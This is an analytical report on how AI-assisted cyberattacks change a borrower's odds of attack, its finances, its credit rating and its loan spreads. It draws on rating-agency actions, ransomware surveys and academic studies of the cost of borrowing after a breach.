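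A much higher figure, 84%, had been circulating since mid-October. It came from a survey by Semperis, which sells protection for companies' login systems. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* describes it as the share of surveyed victims whose attackers had exploited AI, while Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* describes it as the share of attacks that "weaponized AI in some way". These are different measurements, because 69% of the respondents had been targeted more than once in a year.

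Semperis' summary doesn't define "in some way". Read loosely, the phrase would cover an attack in which the criminal used a chatbot to correct the spelling in a deceptive email. Semperis also found that 40% of respondents had suffered an "AI-based" attack, which seems to be a stricter test, although the two percentages don't have the same base. Victims often can't know whether an attacker used AI, because a company that receives a convincing email has little means of telling whether a person or a model wrote it.

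Other vendors get quite different answers. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* puts the share at over a fifth. Proofpoint's *65% of Organizations Affected by Ransomware Say AI Made Attacks More Effective* (2026) surveyed 953 security professionals on a different question, whether they thought AI had helped the attacker. The surveys cover different countries and kinds of attack, so some disagreement is expected, but a spread from about 20% to 84% suggests that most of the difference comes from how each one defines AI involvement.

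Even if accurate, the 84% figure would be of limited use to a lender. It would show the share of attackers who use AI, but many of their attacks would have happened without it. To judge how far AI raises the odds of an attack, a lender would need to know how many additional attacks it causes.

### The case for a smaller effect

In its May report on banks, Moody's itself pointed out that a hacker who finds a flaw still has to identify a workable route to it, gain the necessary access and carry out the attack. Attackers who use AI also make mistakes. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) covered the first confirmed case of its kind, in which a gang planned a mass attack using a flaw in a popular administration tool. The gang's errors probably hindered the attack, and the vendor has since patched the flaw.

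Defenders have the same tools, and in Glasswing's case they had them first. If a software maker uses AI to find a flaw, and its customers install the fix before any criminal learns of the flaw, AI has made those customers safer.

The 106% rise in CVEs also overstates the growth in danger. Most of the newly listed flaws were presumably already in the software, and more were found because more people looked for them with better tools. Attackers use only a small share of listed flaws. Some reports also describe flaws that don't exist. The developers of curl, a tool for transferring data over the Internet, ended their reward program for bug reports in January after a flood of poor AI-generated submissions. Moody's noted that the share of reports identifying a real flaw had fallen from about 15% to about 5%. Most false reports don't get into the CVE register, but checking them takes time that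 developers could spend fixing real flaws.

Some of the best evidence for a smaller effect comes from ransomware victims. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organizations had suffered an attack in the past year. Exploited flaws were no longer the most common root cause, as they had been for three years. Their share fell by 14 percentage points to 18%, according to SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026), while malicious email and phishing together accounted for half. If AI were already causing a surge in attacks through unpatched flaws, the share from exploited flaws would probably have risen.

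This evidence has limits. The share of attacks that exploit unpatched flaws can fall even as their number rises, if other kinds of attack rise faster, such as deceptive emails, which AI is good at writing. The survey also covers a year mostly or entirely before the open-weight models of summer 2026. Its figure conflicts with Verizon's 31% of breaches, perhaps partly because Verizon counts breaches of every kind and Sophos counts only ransomware. Neither figure suggests that unpatched flaws account for most attacks.

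A borrower that patches its own systems can still be attacked through its suppliers. Among rated organizations that had a cyber incident, the share affected through a third party rose from 19% in 2020 to 39% in 2025, Terrelonge said in Actuarial Post.

### The delay between a patch and its installation

The argument that defenders have the same AI tools as attackers is much stronger for companies that make software than for companies that use it. A software maker can use AI to find a flaw, then write the fix. Its customers aren't protected until they install that fix, and AI has done much less to speed up installation. Moody's observed that the new models don't supply ready-made repairs, so a bank still has to make each change without breaking the systems connected to it, some of which are decades old.

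Meanwhile, attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw. Glasswing helps a company that installs updates within days, because it removes flaws that criminals might have found later. A company that takes three months may be worse off for a while, because anyone can now study a flaw that nobody knew about before. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a gradual shift in the project's support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting patched software into use. That seems the right priority, but the project can't make companies install the updates.

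Attackers are taking advantage of this delay sooner. Attar and Habib put the average time from disclosure to exploitation at 11 days, down from a month. Their earlier figure of a month doesn't match Flashpoint's 44-day average for 2025, so the two series probably rest on different data and shouldn't be joined into a single trend. Like Flashpoint's recent averages, the 11-day figure may rise as later attacks on the same flaws are recorded.

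Suppose the 11-day figure is nevertheless right, and that a company closes half of its open flaws every 87 days, the median for issuers Moody's rates. Each flaw then stays open for about 126 days on average. If attackers begin using a flaw on day 44, each flaw exposes the company to attack for an average of 88 days. If they begin on day 11, the average is 115 days, or 30% longer.

For a company that closes half of its flaws every 10 days, exposure per flaw rises from less than one day to nearly seven. That is about a tenfold increase, but it adds only six days, compared with 27 for the slow company. This fits Moody's prediction that companies weak at patching will fall further behind. Faster exploitation alone raises a slow company's risk by less than a third, because that company was already exposed most of the time. A larger rise would require more exploited flaws or more attackers.

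Attar and Habib report that the number of actively exploited flaws has surged and that attackers are using about twice as many zero-days as before the first truly capable open-source models came out. These figures are better evidence than the CVE count because they cover flaws attackers have used, rather than flaws researchers have listed. But they still count flaws, not victims, and investigators with AI tools may be getting better at spotting attacks they would once have missed.

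PHP2Shell, a set of flaws in the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, shows how zero-days and slow patching combine. The flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. According to the Moody's research in Actuarial Post, somebody apparently tried to exploit them four days before the patches came out, when no customer could have patched. Several separate groups then began using them. Moody's thought this fragmentation made one concentrated loss across many insured companies less likely, but each additional group raises the risk to an individual website owner until the patch is installed.

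Terrelonge cited PHP2Shell as an example of AI making flaws easier to weaponize. But the Moody's commentary doesn't establish that the first attackers used AI, and long before language models, criminals were exploiting serious flaws that had no patch yet. PHP2Shell is good evidence that slow patching is dangerous, but only weak evidence of how much AI has added to the risk.

### Bridgewater's one-in-three estimate

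Attar and Habib write that Bridgewater is managing money on the basis of a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack within the next year". This estimate deserves some attention because Bridgewater is a large hedge fund with its own money at stake. But it is a judgment, because nobody has a record of past AI-driven economic crises from which to calculate such a probability.

An investor also has different needs from a lender pricing one loan. The authors say that investors who wait for clear proof of damaging attacks on key infrastructure would act too late. A fund can sensibly prepare for a disaster that probably won't happen if preparing costs little and being unprepared would cost a lot. It may also profit if others come to share its view.

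The estimate is based on a history of cyber incidents that Bridgewater assembled from public disclosures, press coverage and company filings. Both the number of incidents and the share attributed to AI have risen steeply. But journalists and companies have become much more willing to mention AI, which would raise that share even if attackers' use of AI hadn't changed. Bridgewater also adjusts its counts for delays in reporting, so the most recent counts depend partly on how many undisclosed incidents it assumes.

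The one-in-three estimate is for the whole economy, so it can't be converted into the odds for a single borrower. One attack on a payment system might destabilize an economy while leaving most companies' networks untouched. Thousands of small ransomware attacks might ruin some borrowers but hardly register in national statistics. A lender could reasonably use the estimate to stress-test a whole loan portfolio and leave it out when pricing individual loans.

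### Estimating the change for one borrower

Nobody has published a reliable multiplier for AI's effect on the odds of attack, but an analyst can set out assumptions and see which ones matter. The invented company with bad patching has a 2% chance of a serious attack in any year. Suppose that 60% of this risk comes from its unpatched flaws, about twice the share of breaches that Verizon traced to software flaws, and the rest from stolen passwords, deceptive emails and suppliers. The flaws then contribute 1.2 percentage points and everything else 0.8.

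The following results use the earlier figures and assume that the chance of an attack through a flaw is proportional to the number of exploited flaws and to how long each is exposed.

| Assumption | Yearly chance through unpatched flaws | Yearly chance by other routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from AI | 1.2% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Attackers start on day 11 instead of day 44 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
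| They also exploit twice as many flaws | 3.1% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Other kinds of attack also rise by half | 3.1% | 1.2% | 4.3% |

It is therefore reasonable to assume that the odds roughly double, to about 4%, for a badly patched company, though that is toward the upper end of this range. The true figure could be higher if open-weight models catch up with Mythos Preview and criminals learn to use them well, or lower if defenders fix the backlog of old flaws first or if a shortage of skilled criminals, rather than of flaws, limits the number of attacks.

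The largest increase in the table comes from the number of flaws that attackers exploit. The speed of exploitation, which got the headlines, adds much less. An analyst can track the number of exploited flaws without buying data by counting the new entries on CISA's list each month and checking how many affect products the borrower runs.

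## Estimating the damage to a borrower's finances and credit rating

Even if AI doubles the odds of an attack, lenders need to worry only if an attack would cost the borrower enough to weaken its ability to repay. Most attacks haven't cost that much. Moody's said this about the issuers it rated in 2022, according to Insurance Journal (2022), and Fitch Ratings (2025), a rival agency, later said the same about US nonprofit hospitals. A few attacks have contributed to downgrades, though, most often at borrowers that were already weak.

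### How an attack damages a borrower's finances

A company whose systems are down loses sales but still pays wages and rent. Some of those sales are only delayed. A customer waiting for a new car may still buy it a month later, but an airline can't sell seats on a flight that has already left.

A breached company then faces bills for investigators, new equipment, lawyers, fines and settlements. In May, Moody's cited an IBM estimate that a data breach in the US costs $10.2 million on average. Most large companies could pay that without much trouble, although some telecommunications firms have paid far more to settle with regulators.

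Ransoms seldom endanger a large borrower. According to a Moody's report covered by Investment Executive, criminals often base their demands on the victim's revenue and insurance because they know that few organizations will pay a sum that would badly strain them. Many victims then negotiate a lower price. Moody's considered reputational damage and stolen intellectual property harder to measure but potentially significant. If customers leave for good, the company keeps losing profit long after it has paid for repairs.

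A borrower can also run short of cash before it has made much of a loss, since a hospital that can't send bills still has to pay its nurses. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital cyberattacks are now a credit risk* reports that Palomar Health, a Californian hospital system, had to shut down parts of its network after an attack, which severely disrupted its billing. In the August 2026 analysis behind that article, Fitch observed that the largest financial effects often appear during the recovery. Healthcare organizations take an average of nine months to identify and contain a breach.

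Banks have an additional problem because customers can withdraw the deposits that fund them. Moody's warned in May that a severe ransomware attack could erode confidence and liquidity if it disrupted a bank's services for long enough. The agency did not expect any single flaw found by AI to cause a bank to fail.

### The loss at an example company

Suppose the badly patched company from the earlier examples has annual sales of $2 billion and earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA) of $300 million. Analysts use EBITDA as a rough measure of the cash a business produces. The company owes $900 million, so its leverage, or ratio of debt to EBITDA, is 3.0. Rating agencies often say in advance what level of leverage would make them consider a downgrade.

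Ransomware then stops 60% of the company's sales for three weeks. The company normally sells about $115 million in that time, so it loses $69 million of revenue. It avoids the materials and shipping costs of those sales, so its lost profit is about $28 million, or 40% of the lost revenue. Repairs cost another $30 million. If both amounts reduce earnings and the company borrows to cover them, earnings fall to $242 million, debt rises to $958 million and leverage reaches 3.95.

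| Situation | EBITDA | Debt | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | $300m | $900m | 3.00 |
| Year of the attack | $242m | $958m | 3.95 |
| Year of the attack, leaving out repairs as a one-off cost | $272m | $958m | 3.52 |
| Following year, after a full recovery | $300m | $958m | 3.19 |
| Following year, with 5% of sales gone for good | $260m | $958m | 3.68 |
| Year of the attack, if the stoppage lasts 13 weeks | $150m | $1,050m | 7.00 |

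An agency may give the 3.95 little weight because a rating is an opinion about repayment over several years. If customers return, earnings recover and only the $58 million of new debt remains, which the company could pay off fairly quickly. Many analysts would also exclude the repair bill when calculating earnings from the start, since they don't expect the company to pay it again.

They would have less reason to disregard the loss of 5% of sales. The lost sales cost $40 million a year, which is less than the attack itself cost, but leverage stays at 3.68 until the company finds new customers or cuts its debt.

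The length of the stoppage matters even more. A 13-week stoppage raises leverage by 4.0 turns (multiples of earnings), compared with 0.95 for a three-week one, because debt rises while earnings fall. An analyst estimating a borrower's loss should therefore spend more time on how quickly the borrower could resume operations than on the price of repairs.

The company also needs enough cash to last the three weeks. If it can't send invoices, about $115 million of receipts will arrive late, four times the profit it loses. A company with $200 million in cash or unused bank credit would cope, but one with $50 million might miss a payment.

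On average, the risk still looks small. At the earlier 2% yearly chance of a serious attack, the expected loss is about $1.2 million a year, and at 4% it is $2.3 million, less than 1% of EBITDA. But these averages combine many years with no loss and the occasional year with a serious attack, when the company loses $58 million or a good deal more.

### What company accounts show after an attack

Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026) provide the best recent evidence on real losses in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* They studied 338 publicly known incidents at US public companies between 2014 and 2025, including 178 data breaches and 139 ransomware attacks. They matched each victim to a company in the same industry with similar size and profitability, then compared the two companies' accounts from four quarters before the incident to four quarters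 after.

Three quarters after a data breach became public, the victim's liabilities were about 12.9% higher than the comparison would predict, but its operating income showed no lasting fall. Ransomware victims, by contrast, had no significant increase in liabilities, but their operating income was significantly lower three and four quarters later. The money their customers owed them also fell, which fits a period of lost sales and delayed invoices.

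The figure for breaches looks too large to be mostly the cost of the breach. For a company with $2 billion of liabilities, 12.9% is $258 million, about 25 times IBM's average. Mutallimov and colleagues think companies borrow to pay for repairs and better systems. Some may also have been expanding anyway. The matching didn't account for growth, and a company that buys other businesses takes on both debt and more systems for attackers to enter. Mutallimov and colleagues checked that victims and their matches had followed similar paths before the incidents, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

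For ransomware, the direction of the effect on earnings is more reliable than its size. Percentages don't work well for earnings that can be negative, so the researchers used a mathematical transformation that gives great weight to a move from profit to loss. Relatively few companies falling into loss could therefore produce a large average effect. An analyst shouldn't convert the result into a percentage fall in earnings and apply it to a borrower.

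The drop in earnings was clearest two to four quarters after the incident became public. Mutallimov and colleagues cite earlier research on operational losses that found an average of 184 days between discovering an incident and recording it in the accounts. A lender who looks only at the first quarterly report after an attack may therefore underestimate the damage.

If the example company behaved like the average ransomware victim, it might pay its $58 million from cash instead of borrowing. Its leverage would then reach 3.71 rather than 3.95, though analysts who subtract cash from debt would get the same figure either way.

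### Rating actions after attacks

S&P and Fitch use the same rating scale as Moody's but with different letters. Their BBB+ corresponds to Moody's Baa1, and their BBB- to Baa3, the lowest investment grade.

The clearest recent case is the Indian carmaker Tata Motors. On 29 September 2025, Moody's changed the company's outlook from positive to negative after an attack halted production at its British subsidiary, Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). The Week's *Moody's downgrades Tata Motors' outlook over JLR cyber incident* (2025) reported that Moody's called the attack the main reason for the change and expected credit measures to take several months to recover fully. Moody's cut its forecast of Tata Motors' EBITDA for the financial year from about $3 billion to about $850 million, according to Business Today's *Moody's flags prolonged impact of JLR cyberattack* (2025).

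That is a fall of more than 70%, yet Moody's kept the rating at Ba1. It thought the company would probably withstand the incident (Ohri, 2025, *Moody's Cuts Outlook on Tata Motors to Negative Amid JLR Cyberattack*). The loss was so large partly because Tata Motors was about to separate from its commercial vehicle business, which left JLR contributing more than 90% of its earnings. Moody's might not have taken a rating action if the same attack had hit a subsidiary contributing a tenth of earnings.

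S&P followed in late October, moving the outlook for the renamed Tata Motors Passenger Vehicles to negative but keeping the rating at BBB-, S&P's lowest investment-grade rating, according to BasisPoint Insight's *S&P Revises Tata Motors PV Outlook to Negative on JLR Cyberattack Impact* (2025). Three weeks later, JLR reported a quarterly loss of £559 million, caused partly by the attack, according to Bloomberg's *Jaguar Land Rover Slumps to £559 Million Loss on Cyberattack* (2025). JLR expected to use up to £2.5 billion of cash over the year, having previously aimed to keep its cash roughly level.

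Hospitals account for most of the actual downgrades. A Fitch executive quoted by Chief Healthcare Executive (2025) called Palomar the first hospital to have its rating downgraded in connection with a cyberattack. He presumably meant the first at Fitch, because Moody's had already cut Mount Sinai Hospital in New York by two notches. *Our heat map shows sectors with $7.1 trillion in debt* (2024), Moody's survey of cyber risk by industry, describes both that downgrade and Moody's negative outlook on Ascension, a much stronger hospital group, as "cyber event-related".

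In February 2025, Fitch lowered the credit rating of a hospital, apparently Frederick Health in Maryland, from BBB+ to BBB. Ransomware had forced Frederick to shut down its computers and divert ambulances. But Fitch also cited a slow financial rebound, and Palomar, the other hospital attacked, already had falling patient numbers. Becker's Hospital Review concluded that the attacks accelerated existing financial stress at both hospitals.

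A cyberattack on another company can contribute to a hospital's downgrade. Fitch cut ACMC Healthcare in Ohio from BBB+ to BBB in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *18 health system rating downgrades* (2026). One reason was disrupted income after the attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims. ACMC had also spent its own money on buildings and was installing new records software, so it is unclear how much the attack contributed to the one-notch downgrade.

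S&P cut Bank of Valletta in Malta from BBB to BBB- in 2019 after a cyberattack, citing operational risks and governance weaknesses, according to Park (2026), in *Cyber risk gains ground in Korean financial firms' credit ratings*. Park also reports a milder response in Korea, where Korea Ratings lowered Lotte Card's "risk management" score in March 2026 after the company disclosed a breach affecting about 2.97 million customers. That score is one component of a credit assessment, and lowering it is not the same as a downgrade.

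| Issuer | Agency | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Valletta | S&P | 2019 | BBB to BBB- |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | Moody's | By November 2024 | Baa1 to Baa3, negative outlook |
| Ascension | Moody's | By November 2024 | Outlook from stable to negative |
| Frederick Health (apparently) | Fitch | February 2025 | BBB+ to BBB |
| Tata Motors | Moody's | September 2025 | Outlook from positive to negative, Ba1 unchanged |
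| Tata Motors Passenger Vehicles | S&P | October 2025 | Outlook to negative, BBB- unchanged |
| ACMC Healthcare | Fitch | 2026 | BBB+ to BBB |

The list is incomplete, but every action on it came after an attack. None was a downgrade based solely on a borrower's weak defenses, though S&P has said it could lower a rating for that reason.

### Attacks that left ratings unchanged

Several much more famous attacks did not visibly affect ratings. Attackers repeatedly stole personal data from customers of T-Mobile, AT&T and the Australian telecom company Optus, and these thefts led to substantial settlements. In November 2024, Moody's still rated all three companies investment grade, with stable outlooks. It did lower T-Mobile's score for social risks, part of its environmental, social and governance (ESG) assessment, because the company had suffered so many incidents.

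The insurer CNA also kept its ratings after an attack in 2021. S&P Global credited its quick response, including its communication with customers, brokers, investors and regulators. In November 2023, a cyberattack stopped work at several ports run by DP World Australia, which moves roughly two-fifths of Australia's goods. A year later, Moody's rated the company Baa2 with a stable outlook.

The July 2024 outage at Delta Air Lines is a useful comparison, although no hacker caused it. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and Delta took more than a week to resume normal operations. Moody's expected substantial losses, but four months later Delta's outlook was positive.

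These cases differ in several ways from those that led to rating actions. T-Mobile and AT&T lost data but could keep selling phone service, whereas JLR couldn't build cars. Delta's stoppage was over in days, while JLR's lasted about a month. Frederick and Palomar had little financial room before the attacks. Reserves also mattered in healthcare, according to a report quoted by The Bond Buyer. They had let many hospitals absorb the one-time costs of attacks, and pressure on ratings was expected mainly at hospitals whose credit was already weak.

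This is fairly good news for the example company, whose EBITDA falls by 19%. Moody's forecast a fall of more than 70% for Tata Motors, which kept its rating. The earlier assumption that one in five serious attacks lowers the rating by a notch now looks high for a company like this. If 1% of the 9,500 issuers that Moody's studied suffered a serious attack each year, that rate would mean 19 downgrades a year, and the public record suggests far fewer. One in 20 may be more accurate for a company with moderate debt, and one in five for a borrower as financially stretched as Palomar. These are rough judgments, because nobody publishes a full count of serious attacks or of the downgrades that follow them.

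### How Moody's scores cyber risk by sector

Moody's heat map is its most systematic attempt to rank industries by cyber risk. The November 2024 edition, which updated one from 2022 and appears to be the latest, rates 71 sectors as Low, Moderate, High or Very High.

Exposure counts for 60% of the score. Moody's analysts rate it by judging how digitized a sector is and how heavily the rest of the economy depends on it. Mitigation, meaning the sector's defenses, counts for the other 40%. Moody's measures it with Bitsight scans and a 2023 survey of issuers.

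Cyber risk had risen in 16 sectors, which together had $7.1 trillion of debt, or 9% of the $82 trillion that Moody's rated. Telecommunications, airlines and power generation projects moved up to the Very High risk category, joining utilities and nonprofit hospitals. Sectors at High or Very High risk accounted for about 34% of all rated debt, up from 28% in 2022.

Some of that increase probably comes from a change in method. In 2022, Moody's gave exposure and mitigation equal weight. It said its greater emphasis on exposure was one reason five sectors moved down, and the same change presumably helped move others up.

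Parts of the heat map also conflict with Moody's later patching data. Utilities score Very High, yet fewer than a third of them had a known exploited vulnerability older than 45 days in a typical month of 2025. Media and entertainment fell to Moderate, although more than 60% of companies in that sector had one. This is probably mainly because Moody's gives weight to a sector's importance, so the score reflects harm to society as well as harm to lenders. A power cut can cost a region far more than it costs the power company, and some regulators let utilities recover security spending.

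Lenders can best use the heat map to decide which borrowers to question first. Moody's points out that individual issuers may be more or less exposed than their sector. The attack on JLR isn't much of a test of the map's accuracy, because although Moody's had moved carmakers from Moderate to High ten months earlier, it moved ten other sectors up to High at the same time.

Moody's does not publish a formula for converting a sector's score into a rating. In individual ratings, cyber risk mostly appears under ESG. Moody's treated both the thefts from T-Mobile and the shutdown at JLR as "customer relations" risks, which it counts as social, while S&P Global treats cybersecurity as a governance issue. The category matters less than whether the analyst thinks the damage will last.

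### How often rated organizations have incidents

According to figures attributed to Moody's, about 7% of rated organizations have a cyber incident each year, up from 4% to 5% before. In the same figures, past victims appear to be four to five times as likely as others to have an incident. The exact periods are unclear, so the numbers are best taken as approximate.

The higher rate for past victims doesn't show that one attack causes another, because an organization with thousands of public systems and careless suppliers will tend to appear in the data repeatedly. Past incidents are still worth asking about, since they may reveal weaknesses that a scan can't detect.

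Most of the increase may have come through suppliers, whose security flaws the borrower can't patch. Actuarial Post reported that third-party incidents rose from 19% to 39% of affected organizations. If the overall incident rate was about 4.5% in 2020 and 7% in 2025, then incidents through third parties rose from about 0.9% of organizations a year to 2.7%, while all other incidents rose only from 3.6% to 4.3%. On those assumptions, suppliers accounted for about three quarters of the growth.

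In an older S&P Global sample, about 15% of attacks came through vendors. S&P counted attacks, while Moody's counted affected organizations. Since one attack on a supplier can affect hundreds of its customers, both figures could be right.

At an incident rate of 7%, about 665 of the 9,500 issuers would have an incident each year. Even if Moody's took 20 rating actions a year over cyberattacks, only about one incident in 33 would lead to a rating action. Incident counts include small data leaks as well as month-long shutdowns, so a higher count is weak evidence of credit damage unless severe incidents also increase.

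### How other rating agencies view AI-enabled attacks

The other agencies broadly agree with Moody's that AI makes attacks faster, but they put more emphasis on management and recovery than on patching.

S&P published *Hype Or Not, Mythos Signposts AI's Growing Importance In Cybersecurity* on 26 May 2026. S&P argued that AI is already changing the speed and probability of attacks, according to Auto Remarketing's *S&P Global Ratings ponders if Anthropic's Mythos is 'inflection point' or 'evolution'*. But "AI has not changed what effective cybersecurity looks like," S&P wrote, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. S&P worried that AI agents could turn a single break-in into an outage across many systems, which would prolong the stoppages that hurt borrowers most.

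S&P also considers whether the people overseeing AI can stop a project or only give advice, and whether the chief information security officer (CISO) has a say in strategy. This follows from its long-standing view, set out in 2022, that companies with weak cybersecurity tend to manage other risks badly too. A year later, S&P wrote that having or lacking a system to detect threats was "unlikely to have direct credit rating implications" (quoted in Mitchell, 2023, *S&P Global says early detection programs are key*). A missing safeguard would count mainly as evidence of how the company is run, and a backlog of old flaws presumably would too.

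Fitch expects flaws to outnumber patches in the short to medium term, according to Claims Journal's *AI Use in Cybersecurity Could Show Holes in Short Term, Says Fitch* (2026). Still, it told water utilities and hospitals in August that resilience matters more than prevention (Geller, 2026, *Fitch explains how water, healthcare organizations can keep strong credit ratings*), which fits the rating record. Fitch also sees the greatest danger where money is short. In September, *As AI spreads, Midwest's summer cyberattacks may be just the beginning* (Shea, 2026) described attackers using AI against cash-strapped American communities, which can afford neither good defenses nor a long recovery.

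Fitch's October stress test of AI and credit did not cover cyberattacks. Beinsure's *AI Could Trigger Rating Downgrades in High-Risk Sectors, Insurance Insulated* (2026) lists the test's three scenarios as disruption of existing businesses, overinvestment in AI, and losses on loans and investments tied to AI. Fitch gave each a 10% to 20% chance over five years and found limited effects on ratings in about 86% of the 107 subsectors it tested. Because the test left out cyberattacks, it is not evidence for or against Moody's warning.

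Morningstar DBRS, a smaller agency, comes closest to Moody's prediction that weak companies will fall further behind. According to Traders Union's *Morningstar DBRS flags AI cyber risk shift for European banks*, it thinks AI tools will help European banks find flaws but give them less time to fix them. Over time, it expects this could widen the gap in credit quality between banks that can pay for modern systems and those with low profits, old technology or complicated outsourcing.

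## Estimating the change in the interest rate

Agencies seldom lower a company's rating after an attack, but banks set the spread on each new loan themselves, and researchers have found that they charge companies more after a data breach. According to the October headlines, lenders would charge more for weak security even before anything had gone wrong. There is less evidence for this, and some of it is contradictory.

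### What goes into a spread

A rough formula for the spread on a loan or bond is:

spread ≈ (yearly chance of default × share of the money lost in a default) + premium

The part in brackets is the expected loss, the average amount lenders lose each year to borrowers who don't repay. The premium compensates lenders for uncertainty about that estimate and for holding debt they can't sell quickly. Large American banks already estimate the chance of default and the share lost for every corporate loan over $1 million, so they could easily include a borrower's cyber risk in those estimates.

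Suppose a borrower has a 0.5% chance of defaulting in any year, and its lenders would lose 60% of their money if it did. Their expected annual loss is 0.30%, or 30 basis points. If weak security raises the chance of default to 0.7%, the expected loss rises by 12 basis points, to 42.

However, the premium may also change. If this borrower's spread started at 150 basis points, 120 of them were premium. If the premium grew in proportion to the expected loss, the spread would reach 210 basis points, a rise of 60 instead of 12. The formula is therefore a better guide to the minimum a lender should add than to the maximum it might add.

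More attacks also raise the chance of default only slightly. For the example company, AI roughly doubled the yearly chance of a serious attack, from 2% to 4%. Suppose one serious attack in 50 drove the company into default. That is pessimistic if only about one in 20 would lower its rating by a single notch. The extra attacks would then add 0.04 percentage points to its yearly chance of default and 2.4 basis points to the expected loss. A lender who knew these odds exactly and charged only for the expected loss would barely change the rate.

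### Bank loans after a data breach

Lenders have charged far more than that once a breach has happened. *Do banks price firms' data breaches?* (Huang and Wang, 2021) compared how loan terms changed at companies that reported a breach and at similar companies that didn't. The study covered 1,081 loans to listed companies from 2003 to 2016, 587 of them to breached companies, according to the American Accounting Association's *Study Finds Data Breaches Cost Affected Companies* (2021).

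The trade publication CFO Dive reported that loan spreads were about 40 basis points, or 22%, wider after a breach. On the average loan of $923 million, that came to almost $3.7 million a year. Dark Reading's *Data Breaches Drive Higher Loan Interest Rates* compares this with 28 basis points for companies with weak internal controls and 65 for companies that had to correct their published accounts. Banks seem to have considered a breach more serious than weak controls but less serious than incorrect accounts.

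Binfarè (2020), in *The Real Effects of Operational Risk*, reached a similar estimate from about 1,000 loans to 122 listed companies that suffered breaches between 2005 and 2015. Binfarè matched each company to another in the same industry with similar size, debt and share-price volatility, then compared their loans over the four years before and after the breach. Breached companies paid spreads 15% to 20% larger, an increase of roughly 30 to 40 basis points from their earlier average of 179. The effect was about three times as large for a first break-in by malicious outsiders.

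The increase remained when Binfarè accounted for each company's S&P rating. Banks were therefore charging more than any change in the rating would explain, and a borrower's spread can widen after an attack even without a downgrade.

Banks changed other terms too. Loans to breached companies were about 15% more likely to include covenants, which are promises to lenders such as keeping debt below a certain multiple of earnings. Huang and Wang also found more covenants and more demands for collateral.

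The two studies shouldn't count as fully independent evidence, because both cover listed companies breached over roughly the same decade and probably include many of the same breaches. The companies were also large, with average assets of about $19 billion in Binfarè's sample, so banks might react differently to the example company, which has sales of $2 billion.

The estimates may be too low. Binfarè points out that some companies might have avoided borrowing after a breach because it was too expensive, which would remove the worst cases from the data. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a severe breach. In *Data Breach Severity and Debt Market Responses*, Evans, Beyer and colleagues (2023) attribute some of the inconsistency in earlier results to this disagreement, and find that severe breaches are associated with more expensive debt.

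An increase of 40 basis points is hard to explain by expected loss alone. If lenders lose 60% of what they are owed in a default, a breach would have to add about 0.67 percentage points to the yearly chance of default to justify that increase. That would more than double the chance for a company that started at 0.5%, and few breaches do that much damage. Huang told Dark Reading that after a breach, lenders don't know what regulators, courts and major customers will do, and that "banks hate uncertainty." Much of the increase is therefore probably a premium for uncertainty.

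Share prices also suggest that the increase would be small. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) studied 119 listed North American companies from 2012 to 2022 and found that their shares fell by an average of 0.89% around news of a cyber incident. The average fall was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the tendency of shares to move together and to swing more than usual around such news. Shareholders lose money before lenders do, so an attack that barely affects the value of the shares shouldn't add much to lenders' expected losses.

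### Bonds of hacked towns and cities

Bond investors have reacted less strongly to attacks on American state and local governments. Curti, Ivanov and colleagues (2023), in *City Hall Has Been Hacked!*, found that after outsiders stole data from a government, the yield on its new bonds was 10 to 13 basis points higher than for similar governments, and stayed higher for more than three years. (A bond's yield is the return that investors get at its current price, so a higher yield on new bonds means a more expensive loan.)

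The estimate later fell by almost half. The Chicago Fed's *Exposure to Cyber Risk and Inadequate Cybersecurity Regulations* (2024), a summary of the revised research, puts the increase at 6 to 7 basis points. The revised data include 1,551 breaches, down from more than 2,500 in the draft, which may explain part of the change. The lower figure is the better one to use. A smaller penalty for governments than for companies is also plausible, since governments can raise taxes and seldom default.

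Jensen and Paine (2023), in *Municipal Cyber Risk*, found no penalty. They compared the bonds of municipalities hit by 153 ransomware attacks between 2013 and 2020 with those of similar municipalities. Yields didn't react for up to six months. Over two years, they fell by 12 to 17 basis points relative to the comparison group. Meanwhile, the hacked municipalities raised the share of their budgets spent on IT by 0.23 percentage points, a sizable increase given that most spend between 1% and 4%.

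Jensen and Paine conclude that investors had already priced in the risk of an attack, then accepted lower yields as the towns improved their systems. They have reasonable evidence that the improvements lowered yields. Towns that spent less on IT were more likely to be hacked, and local employment and business activity didn't change in a way that could explain the cheaper borrowing. It is less certain that investors had already priced in the risk, because yields would also have stayed the same if investors hadn't noticed the attacks or had thought them too small to matter. Baltimore spent $10 million on IT recovery after an attack in 2019, a small sum compared with the city's budget.

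The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Curti and colleagues mainly studied stolen data, while Jensen and Paine studied ransomware. Curti and colleagues did look at 235 ransomware attacks and found that the prices of existing bonds fell by about 13 basis points (0.13%) in the 60 days around them. For bonds with a duration of about six years, the average in the revised research, that price fall corresponds to a yield increase of only about 2 basis points. With a sample of 153 attacks, Jensen and Paine might easily have missed an effect that small.

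Besides the damage a cyberattack does, the publicity it gets may affect interest rates. Andreadis, Kalotychou and colleagues (2023) found that when major newswires reported cyberattacks in a county, yields on new local bonds rose and municipalities borrowed less.

| Study | Attacks | Change compared with similar borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Wang | 139 breaches at listed companies, 2005–2014 | About 40 basis points more on bank loans |
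| Binfarè | Breaches at 122 listed companies, 2005–2015 | 30 to 40 more on bank loans |
| Curti and colleagues, 2023 draft | More than 2,500 government breaches, 2003–2019 | 10 to 13 more on new bonds |
| Chicago Fed, revised version | 1,551 government breaches, 2004–2019 | 6 to 7 more on new bonds |
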